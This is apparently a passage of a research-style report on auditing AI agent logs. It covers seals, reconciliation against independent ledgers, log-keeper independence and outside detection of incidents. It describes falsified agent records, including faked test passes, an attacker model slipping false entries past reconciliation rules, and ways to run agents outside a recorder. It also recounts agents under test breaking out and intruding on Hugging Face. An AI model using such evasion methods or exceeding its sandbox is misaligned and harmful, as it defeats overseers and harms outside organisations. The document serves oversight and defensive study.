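| Emails the agent sends | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a, b | a, b |
| Agent's own log | a, b | a, b |
| Mail gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| "Every email had a grant" | True | False |

Without the gateway's log, an auditor has the same records in both histories. Any definite verdict would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable", as it must for the emails whose recipient nobody logged.

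Signing the log doesn't help, because the agent signs the same two entries either way. The hash chain is also the same, and so is any fingerprint of it that an outsider holds.

The general proof starts with any history in which the claim is true and adds one violating action that the agent leaves out of its log. If no independent record changes as a result, the auditor again has the same records for two different histories. An intact log can therefore support "every action complied" only alongside evidence that an unlogged violation would have changed. Before any dispute arises, operators can check, for each kind of action, which record would change if the agent did it without logging it.

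The proof sets a strict standard because it requires a rule that is never wrong. Working auditors accept some risk of error, and Zhao does not consider the methods they use to manage it, such as sampling. A log from well-tested software, kept by an operator with no motive to omit anything, is still decent evidence of what the agent did. But the reasons to believe the log is complete are the software's testing and the operator's lack of motive, and a signature adds no evidence that nothing was left out.

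### One exception is enough to refute

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. At Zhao's law firm, the claim under audit is that a person had approved a grant for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The email with a chat confirmation but no grant refutes that claim for the whole month, whatever happened to the records of the other emails.

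An email that complied is much weaker evidence. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

Even the refutation depends on a complete log, in this case the server's rather than the agent's. Gaps in that log would make this email undecidable too, like the email from the hour whose server entries the firm had lost. The refutation also assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take, because the gateway shows only a shared account and only the agent's own entry identifies the sender. An agent that falsely logged somebody else's email as its own would invalidate the verdict, but that seems an unlikely kind of fraud.

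The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it lacks the fourth email, which the gateway recorded. A person using the shared account may have sent that email. Otherwise, the agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry.

No outsider holds a fingerprint of this log, so somebody could also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain. An anchored fingerprint would have ruled out later removal, but not the other explanations. Zhao also recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. The fourth email is known only from the gateway's log.

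Zhao didn't test the method on a real agent, but experiments on real software show that the problem isn't hypothetical.

### Entries that go missing by accident

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the records of SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, which was run unmodified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. It also refuses a reply and saves no record of the exchange when it rejects an argument in a call. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had gaps.

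The records left out calls that were refused, like the blocked first email in the customer-service example. Those calls never ran, so omitting them hid no effects on the machine, but an investigator may care a great deal about what an agent tried to do. Each record still looked complete and orderly. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

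Logs can also lose entries when several processes write to them at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that places a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between an agent and the operating system. When the actions ran one after another, every action had all its log entries. With simultaneous writers, entries disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
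|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines, or entries that were only partly intact. The software that read the log skipped these lines silently, so nobody would have noticed the damage without a separate check that counted them. A hash chain built from the surviving lines would still have been valid.

Jing fixed the loss by making each process lock the file, write its entry in one go and force it onto the disk before releasing the lock. After that, no entries were lost with one, two, four or eight writers in five repetitions each, but every write took about 4.5 times as long. These figures come from one program on one Windows computer, so other systems will lose more or fewer entries. But the setup is ordinary enough that an operator whose agents share a log file should test it under load, because a test with one agent won't reveal the problem.

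### What a seal and a careful reader miss

Dai and colleagues asked whether someone who wasn't present at a run could check the harness's record of it. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 kept no such log.

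A language model made these judgments and had to quote a file and line for each. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. People checked a sample of the first model's other judgments, but not these. The study excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The result is still believable because the standard requires something the framework didn't write, which a framework can hardly supply alone.

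The researchers then tested a seal by adding a hash chain to the record kept by the coding harness aider. They modified aider to falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, saying that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

A careful reader might notice changes that the chain can't detect. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, either removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They had refined the changes until a model given both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one. AI models and people then read single versions and judged whether somebody had altered them.

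| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Unaltered copies judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini also suspected two in five of the genuine records, which makes its 85% less impressive. On the aider records with a missing reply, the readers were close to guessing. Claude flagged 7 of those 14 records as unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, along with 11 of 14 honest ones.

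The same models could name the software fault in 74% to 91% of the original runs, so they understood what they were reading. However, they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. Newer models may read more closely, but they still can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

### Comparing two records in both directions

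What did work was a second record. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and a recorder on the machine logged every process that started and every file that changed. A program then reconciled the ledger with the harness's record as follows:

1. It splits both into units, each being one piece of the agent's text, one tool call's arguments or one tool result.
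2. It looks for each unit of the ledger in the harness's record. A unit that is missing there is an omission.
3. It looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. A unit that is missing there is a fabrication or a rewrite.

The law firm's auditor also needs to check each log against the other. The fourth email is in the gateway's log but missing from the agent's, so the auditor finds it by looking up each gateway entry in the agent's log. Looking up the agent's entries in the gateway's log would uncover an email that the agent logged but never sent.

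Each record format needed a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. These exemptions are the likeliest source of flattering results, since anyone can remove false alarms by exempting whatever caused them. Dai and colleagues therefore ran tests of increasing strictness:

| Records | When the rules were written | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
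|---|---|---|---|
| First set, compared with the originals | On these records | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out set, one record at a time | Splitting rules before, some exemptions after | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | All before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | All before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The count of 1 in the second row depends on exemptions that the researchers wrote after seeing the records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 records, most of them for the same harmless reason: the harness saves a final tool result but never sends it back to the model. The third row is better evidence on false alarms because the researchers had fixed every rule before the first run. The program reported omissions in 15 of that row's 84 unaltered records, and these reports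 were correct because SWE-agent's tool calls were missing.

A program with very loose rules would also raise no false alarms. To rule out that explanation, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the program flagged all 199.

The ledger needed 1.08 times the space of the records it was used to check, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers actually stored it. The proxy added about a millisecond per call.

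### Where the comparison fails

Some of the missed changes were in parts of a record that the rules don't check, such as the prompts that the harness writes. Others affected a run's last tool result, which never reaches the model and so never passes through the proxy. In one case, an exemption for shortened tool results hid a real alteration.

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. It succeeded with 35, all through the same gap. After the first round, they changed one line to make the rule stricter. The new rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. An operator should expect to keep repairing rules like these.

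A harness that also gives the model false results is harder to catch, because a proxy on the model's traffic records the same false results and the two records agree. To test this, the researchers inserted code that changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached either the model or the record. The code did this in 11 of 14 runs. The proxy's part of the ledger contained the false result each time, and it misled one of the AI readers that received it. But the recorder on the machine had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system to report success or failure. Comparing exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 runs with unaltered results.

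An exit code shows whether a program failed but not what it printed, so this check works for software tests but much less well for something like a database query that returns the wrong customer. A log kept at the database would be the natural second record for such a query.

The ledger is also only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. For the 84 runs in the third row, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

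The experiments show that comparing two records can reveal omissions that checking a seal or reading the log does not. But they used only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet shown that reconciliation works as well on an agent that runs for days, shortens its history and hands work to others.

### Counting the entries that should exist

Sometimes there is no second record of each action, but somebody knows how many entries there ought to be. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple ratio for this, called mandatory-event coverage:

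```
C = M / N_expected
```

N_expected is the number of events that a policy or workflow requires the log to record. M is the number of those events with at least one validated entry. Several entries for the same event count once.

Suppose a company requires a logged approval for every refund above $500, and its bank statement lists 40 such refunds. If the log holds approvals for 38 of them, C is 38/40, or 0.95, and the company has two refunds to investigate.

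The check depends on counting the refunds from the bank statement. If the company had counted them from the agent's own log, and the log had lost both the refund and the approval in two cases, C would have been 38/38 despite the missing records. Brömme therefore insists that N_expected come from a source other than the log under test.

As Brömme also says, a score of 1 doesn't prove that a log is complete, because the score covers only events that somebody thought to require. If an agent quietly uploads a customer table, the upload adds nothing to N_expected because no workflow requires it, and C stays at 1. The ratio is good for finding skipped approvals and broken loggers, but nearly useless for finding the unexpected actions that cause many incidents. Brömme hasn't tested the ratio on a real system.

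Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries without an outside count. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, places separate recorders, called witnesses, at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task handovers. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing, though not what it contained. But an action on a channel without a witness never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

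### "Complete by construction"

Ordinary telemetry lets an action go ahead even if it isn't recorded. Claude Code, for instance, keeps working when its telemetry collector is unreachable. Some recent designs allow an action only if it is recorded. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway outside the model that ties every action it admits to a piece of evidence and denies any action it can't tie to one.

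The best argument for calling a log complete by design is that the agent can't skip an entry, because the component that writes it also controls the only way to act. If the recorder breaks, the agent stops, so the operator learns of the failure from an outage rather than from a gap in the log months later. The checks can also be fast. Muruaga measured a 99th-percentile authorization time of 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine.

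*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a log that is "complete by construction". One component decides on every action and writes one record per decision. The controls for the network, identities, devices and data then add to that record whether they carried out the decision. Completeness therefore doesn't depend on each developer remembering to log.

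Other designs offer narrower guarantees. The log in *Faramesh* (2026) contains every authorization decision but no effects, so it can show that the system allowed an email but not that the email was sent. *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats bypassing the gateway as a threat to defend against, and aims to show that every action with an effect stayed within what the gateway had authorized. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) address the related problem that researchers can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Their tool registers every run it observes, including failed ones, with an outside service.

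Each promise rests on an assumption:

| Design | What the record should cover | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | Every action the gateway admits | Nobody compromises the gateway, the evidence store or the keys |
| Tallam | Every decision and how the controls carried it out | The deciding component is trustworthy |
| *Faramesh* | Every authorization decision | The trusted software builds and stores the log correctly |
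| *HANSARD* | Every event on the witnessed channels | No relevant action uses another channel |
| *Proof of Execution* | Every action with an effect | Nobody takes over the root of trust that seals the recorder's entries |
| Keita and Homan | Every run under the observer | No run takes place elsewhere, and the operating system reports honestly |

The assumptions are reasonable when the agent is the suspect and a competent operator runs the gateway, but much less so when the operator is the suspect, because the operator usually controls the component that has to be trustworthy.

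All of these designs also need the agent to have no route around the recorder, which somebody has to check on each machine. Dai and colleagues achieved this in a small setting by confining each of their 84 GPT-5.5 runs to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. But confinement can change how an agent behaves. In a repeat of the aider test, the harness could no longer download a file with the model's settings and fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after one call, and the researchers had to set the limit by hand and start again.

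Jing's tests show that a boundary can have gaps. An operating-system sandbox blocked most of the forbidden actions that the policy gate had let through, but in one of the 66 attempts that could be evaluated, an action outside the permitted area took effect with no sign of a refusal. The same project's benchmark also found four defects in the project's own software that had not come up in design review. A claim that a log is complete "by construction" therefore has to be tested on the installed system, including with attempts to get around the recorder.

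An operator that can't close every route can keep several independent records, so that an action missing from one still appears in another. With the nightly backup job, for example, an MCP gateway would miss the upload but an egress proxy would record it. A second record adds little if it has the same blind spot as the first, and a second gateway in front of the model would also miss the upload. Reconciling the records can't reveal an action that avoids every recorder, which is why Zhao lists such an action among the things that even a full set of records can't exclude.

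### What attested hardware adds

Many of the assumptions in the table depend on trusting whoever runs the recorder. Special hardware can reduce the need for that trust. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Through remote attestation, the hardware can sign a statement containing a fingerprint of the code running in that environment. An outsider compares this with the fingerprint of the published code, and a match shows that the operator hasn't swapped in a different version.

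*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to a wrapper around an agent. The wrapper's safety-checking code is public, while the agent inside can stay secret. All inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper. Each reply comes with a signed statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a hash of the input and the reply, so the user can verify that the public code handled that exchange. If a recorder replaced the safety check or ran beside it, an outsider could confirm that the operator hadn't installed a version that drops inconvenient entries.

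Gateways especially need attestation, because an ordinary one can read and alter what passes through it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists what a dishonest operator of a model gateway could do, including substituting a cheaper model, rewriting a response and inventing usage figures. Attesting the gateway's code solves only part of the problem, because a useful gateway chooses between models and providers while it runs, and a fingerprint of the code taken at the start cannot record those choices. The proposed system therefore also signs a record at the end of each request, which the customer can use to check which of the permitted routes the request took.

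Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is correct. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the hardware faithfully executes whatever code it is given. If the published recorder ignores shell commands, the attested one will too, so someone has to read the code to find such gaps. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, and that attesting individual runs doesn't produce a tamper-evident trail across several agents. It also notes that attestation hardware is unavailable for most models that customers reach through a cloud service.

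Even a flawless attested recorder provides evidence only about what passes through it. An operator could run one copy of its agent behind the recorder and another on an ordinary server with the same credentials. Every attestation for the first copy would verify, and the recorder's log would contain no sign of the second. Someone could detect the second copy by comparing the recorder's log with those of the services the agent acts on, if the services had logged calls that the recorder had not.

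## What it means for the log keeper to be independent

A retailer can hire an outside firm to record what its customer-service agent does and still control most of what ends up in the log. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong people, and the payment company that lost the money asks for the record. Although the outside firm wrote every entry, the record is less independent than it looks, because the retailer chose which of the agent's connections went through the firm's gateway, has a password that can delete old entries, and can cancel the contract next month.

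The payment company should ask five questions about the log:

- Who runs the software that writes the entries?
- Who decides which traffic reaches that software?
- Who holds the storage and the signing keys?
- Who pays the log keeper and can dismiss it?
- Who may read the entries, and who can refuse to show them?

The answers matter most when the retailer is under suspicion, because having an outside party write the log isn't enough if the retailer can still decide which actions pass through the logger and delete the records.

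### Five possible log keepers

| Log keeper | Writes the entries | Decides what reaches the log | Holds storage and keys | Pays | Can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logging its own agents | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and anyone it admits |
| Customer running an open-source gateway | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, and anyone it admits |
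| Cloud company that also sells models | Cloud company | Customer, through its settings | Shared: Amazon holds CloudTrail's signing key, and the customer holds the log files | Customer | Customer and cloud company |
| Specialist startup that hosts the log | Startup | Customer | Startup, though the customer may be able to delete entries | Customer | Customer and startup |
| Service the agent acted on | Service | The agent can't use the service without reaching it, but the customer may choose which events it logs | Usually the service | Service, or the customer through its subscription | Service, and usually its customer |

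A developer that uses its own agents to write code or test new models is both the operator and the model provider. Its log can be the most detailed of the five, because the developer can add data from inside the model. If separate teams run the agent and keep the log, the log may also be a good way to catch a misbehaving agent. But both teams answer to the same chief executive, so the separation is of little use to a regulator who suspects the company itself.

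When a customer runs an open-source gateway, its log is independent of the model's developer, though not of the customer. If the developer denies that its model sent a certain reply, the customer has a copy that the developer couldn't edit. But the customer could have invented the reply, so the copy is most convincing when it matches something the developer stored.

The customer also has to keep strangers out of the gateway. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 internet-facing deployments of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway for language models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no key. An auditor who received a log from one of these gateways would first have to find out who else could have changed the gateway's settings.

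AWS keeps the CloudTrail logs, but it also sells access to AI models and runs tool servers. It stops being a neutral log keeper if a model or service it sold may have caused the loss.

A startup that sells only logging has fewer conflicts of this kind, but a company that sells agents may later buy it. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 13 tools for recording agents, and larger companies have bought or agreed to buy seven of them. The buyers include the security company CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, which sells its own AI agents, and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers.

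Ten of the 13 tools are open source or have an open-source edition, which customers can generally run on their own machines. When they do, the customer keeps the log and the startup only supplies the software. In a dispute, the startup can explain how the software works but can't vouch for what the customer did with it.

When vendors argue for outside records, they sometimes consider only independence from the agent. *AI agent audit trails*, published on 1 December by the data-infrastructure company Redpanda, argues that regulators need a record captured by infrastructure that the agent can't touch. That requirement is right, but it doesn't separate the log keeper from the agent's operator. Redpanda also sells managed agents with auditing included, and if a customer buys that package, the same firm runs the agent and records its conduct.

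The service that the agent acted on is the hardest log keeper to avoid, because an agent can't move money out of a bank account without the bank's computers. But the bank's log covers only what happened at the bank, not the request that set the agent to work. The service may also share the blame. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service can be both the target of an agent's actions and a source of hostile content, as an email inbox is when a stranger's message contains instructions. If the email company should have filtered out that message, it is no longer a neutral log keeper. And if the operator runs the service itself, as it might with a database, the service's log isn't independent of the operator.

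### The case for an outside vendor

The simplest argument for an outside vendor is that a manager can't quietly edit a log held by another company to hide an agent's mistake. Even a friendly vendor would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers if it falsified evidence for a client. An outside vendor protects only the entries it has already received, and only if the customer can't delete them.

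A vendor can also put records from many models into one format. A large company may use coding agents from several developers, each with its own log format. Agent Beacon, one of the tools in the directory, records prompts, tool calls, commands, file edits and approvals from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and more than 20 other harnesses, in a format based on OpenTelemetry. An investigator can then search all the records together. A vendor that hosted logs for many companies could also notice when the same failure occurred at several of them, while a single developer could do this only for its own model.

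The biggest practical advantage is that the vendor needs only the customer's consent, because the customer can usually copy its own traffic to a third party without asking the developer. The customer must still comply with its contracts and data protection law, since the prompts may contain information about people who never agreed to have it shared.

That advantage disappears for agents that a developer runs inside its own laboratory. The developer is then also the customer, and an outside firm can't record anything until the developer gives it access.

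### What the customer still controls

A customer can avoid an outside recorder by running some of its agents where the recorder can't see them. Blocking direct connections to model providers and checking the providers' bills would help, but the customer does the blocking and receives the bills. A contract could require the model provider to send its usage totals straight to the log keeper, which could then at least compare them with the log without relying on the customer.

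Many customers can also get much the same function from a company they already use, such as AWS or Snowflake, without adding a supplier or showing their data to another firm. If a customer only wants to debug its agents, this is probably the better choice. To compete, a specialist has to offer better analysis or more separation, and a company that fears what its log might reveal has little reason to pay extra for separation.

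The customer normally pays the log keeper, whichever one it chooses. This creates a conflict of interest that financial auditors also face, since an auditor who reports that a client's accounts may be wrong risks losing the client. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, US law barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also required a committee of each company's independent directors to hire the auditor, although the company still pays.

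Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, applies the lesson to AI audits. She argues that a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls isn't an objective judge of them, and that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Her examples are convincing, although her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter standards. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, work to defined criteria and face independent quality review.

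A vendor that only keeps a log is in an easier position than an auditor in one respect, because it copies traffic without issuing an opinion and so makes fewer judgements that the client could try to influence. The client is more likely to put pressure on the vendor when records stop arriving. If a third of the client's agents disappear from the log, the vendor can raise the alarm, send a polite email or do nothing, and the client, which alone pays the vendor, may prefer that it do nothing. A contract could require the vendor to report such gaps to the client's board or insurer also. It would be better still if the insurer, or a business partner that relies on the agent, hired the vendor and could dismiss it.

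### The log keeper as a security risk

A firm that keeps full agent logs for many customers holds their prompts, personal data and business secrets in one place. It may also hold working passwords and keys without intending to.

LiteLLM's gateway had this problem in March 2026. LiteLLM disclosed that when certain custom safety filters were in use, the gateway could copy complete request headers, including API keys in plain text, into its spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access could read the keys. A gateway that logs responses may also store credentials that appear in ordinary traffic. LiteLLM has seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub access token into a response body, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

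Attackers also compromised LiteLLM's software twice in 2026. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. The versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reported.

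The second attack began with a key that LiteLLM had published by accident in May. Staff noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. According to Jensen and Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, an attacker used the key on 10 October to enter the platform that ran LiteLLM's own AI agents. The platform held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.

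On 21 October the attacker used the unrevoked key, along with tokens stolen from two engineers, to make LiteLLM's own release system build, sign and publish a malicious version. That version stayed on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours, but no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

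LiteLLM normally required an account locked to a physical device in its office to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish updates faster. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. A log vendor that requires two people to approve a deletion has the same weakness if one account can turn off the requirement.

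The March attack affected people who had installed the LiteLLM package themselves, but not customers of LiteLLM's hosted service. Running the gateway on their own servers did not protect them, because the malicious code ran there too.

Some of the usual checks on a recorder would also not have caught the October release. LiteLLM's own system had signed it, and hardware attestation that compared a gateway with the published package would have found a match. The malicious code could load tools for running further commands, so an attacker might have changed what an infected gateway wrote to the log. An auditor should be suspicious of every entry that such a gateway made after the release was installed, even if the hash chain verifies.

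A breach at Mixpanel, a web-analytics company, exposed much less. Mixpanel measured how people used OpenAI's developer website and didn't record agents. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and user identifiers among the data, but no prompts, API requests, passwords or keys. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

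The people whose details leaked had dealt with OpenAI and hadn't chosen Mixpanel. People whose data passes through an agent often won't have chosen the log keeper either, and they have more at stake, because a web-analytics company can do its job without prompts, but a log that omits what the agent read and sent is often useless to an investigator.

| Incident | What was exposed or sought | Stored agent logs involved? |
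|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Contact details, locations and user identifiers | No |
| LiteLLM logging fault, March 2026 | API keys in plain text, visible to people with access to the logs | Yes, as the place where the keys appeared |
| LiteLLM attack, March 2026 | Credentials on machines that installed the package | Not the known target |
| LiteLLM attack, October 2026 | Credentials on infected machines, including those stored in gateway databases | Not the main target |

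As a defence, the customer can encrypt the entries and release keys selectively, as the Agent Flight Recorder allows. But a vendor that can't read the entries can't spot an incident in them. That may be acceptable if the vendor was hired only to preserve evidence. A vendor hired to raise alarms could read the traffic as it passes and store only encrypted copies, though an intruder who took over the gateway could still read new traffic.

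An outside gateway can also do damage without an attacker. In July LiteLLM changed how it rearranged some requests that Claude Code sent through Amazon's model service. The replies were still correct, but the provider could no longer reuse as much of its earlier processing, and the customers who reported the problem saw their daily spending double or triple. In September a fault in LiteLLM's record of failed model calls helped exhaust the memory of one customer's servers, causing thousands of errors. A recorder that receives a copy of the traffic can't rewrite requests or block dangerous ones.

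### Cost and retention

Dynatrace surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises and found that half of their organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it has an interest in the finding, especially since it bought Arize, the maker of one of the 13 agent-recording tools, in October. The survey covers logs of every kind, so the 86% isn't an estimate of the share of agent actions that go unrecorded.

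Still, the respondents' reasons apply to agents as well. A large enterprise in the survey spends close to $2.5 million a year on logging tools, about half of its monitoring budget. Two-thirds of the organisations said the cost of managing logs had outgrown their value. Engineering or cost-control teams usually decide on the cuts, though they may never have to investigate a breach.

The way a company chooses which log entries to keep matters as much as how many it keeps. Suppose it keeps a random 14% of its agent's entries, and an investigator needs five entries from one job. The chance that all five were kept is 0.14 to the fifth power, or about one in 19,000. If the company instead keeps every entry for a random 14% of jobs, the chance is 14%. Real companies don't choose purely at random, and a sensible one would keep all entries for payments and deletions.

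Storing full prompts and documents for years, securing them and handling requests to delete personal data could easily cost more than the recording service itself. Fiddler, another tool in the directory, charges $0.002 per trace on its developer plan, so recording an agent that completes 10,000 jobs a day, with one trace each, would cost about $7,300 a year.

A contract can fix how long an outside log keeper holds the entries, so that a cost-control team can't shorten the period on its own. But longer storage gives a thief more to steal. One compromise is to delete most of the content after some months but keep times, tool names, identities and fingerprints for longer. Investigators could still establish that the agent sent an email on a certain day, even if the email's text was gone.

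### What might open the laboratories

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

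None of the four commitments grants anyone access to action logs. A serious audit would probably include some of the agents' records, because an auditor could hardly test whether a company detects misbehaving agents without them. But the company and its auditor can decide between themselves what the auditor sees, whether that is live access to every tool call or a folder of examples that the company selects.

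The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Desai notes that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

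On 3 December the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December. The White House statement, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), commits them to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by then. This wording leaves unclear whether the auditor is supposed to do the monitoring, which would require a continuing supply of records. If only the internal team monitors, the auditor may visit once and read reports. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

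Government officials might eventually see some of the evidence themselves. In an October television interview, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He didn't specify which records officials could demand.

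Illinois has gone further. A law signed in July 2026 makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor the keeper of the action logs or automatically give the auditor access to all of them, and it is unclear how much of them the Illinois auditors will be able to see. If a developer deletes its agents' logs after six months, the minimum that EU law will set for high-risk systems, an auditor who comes once a year will find half of the year's logs missing.

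## Detecting and reconstructing incidents from outside records

An agent that reaches the internet leaves traces on other people's computers, even if the accord's auditors never see the laboratory's action logs. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, acted against organisations that had no part in the tests. Some of those organisations detected the activity from their own records, but an Australian government agency learned of its incident from an email almost three months later.

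Noticing an incident means realising that something is wrong. Attributing it means establishing that an agent did it, and whose agent it was. Reconstructing it means working out what the agent did, in what order and with what effect. These three tasks can happen weeks apart and rely on different records. A website's moderators can delete strange pages without knowing that an agent wrote them, and a developer can store a complete record of a break-in without anyone there having read it.

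### An intruder at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Who knew at the time |
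|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects network scanning inside OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI's responders |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | Nobody |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's production machines, then run commands on them | Nobody |
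| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual identity-related requests at OpenAI | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match | Both companies |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion from its own security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an automated system that collects signals from the company's machines and a language model that sorts the real ones from the daily noise. Several signals together exposed the break-in. The company had no access to the agents' model and didn't know which one it was, or even whether it was a commercial service or one that anyone can download. It could still close the security hole, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the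 affected machines.

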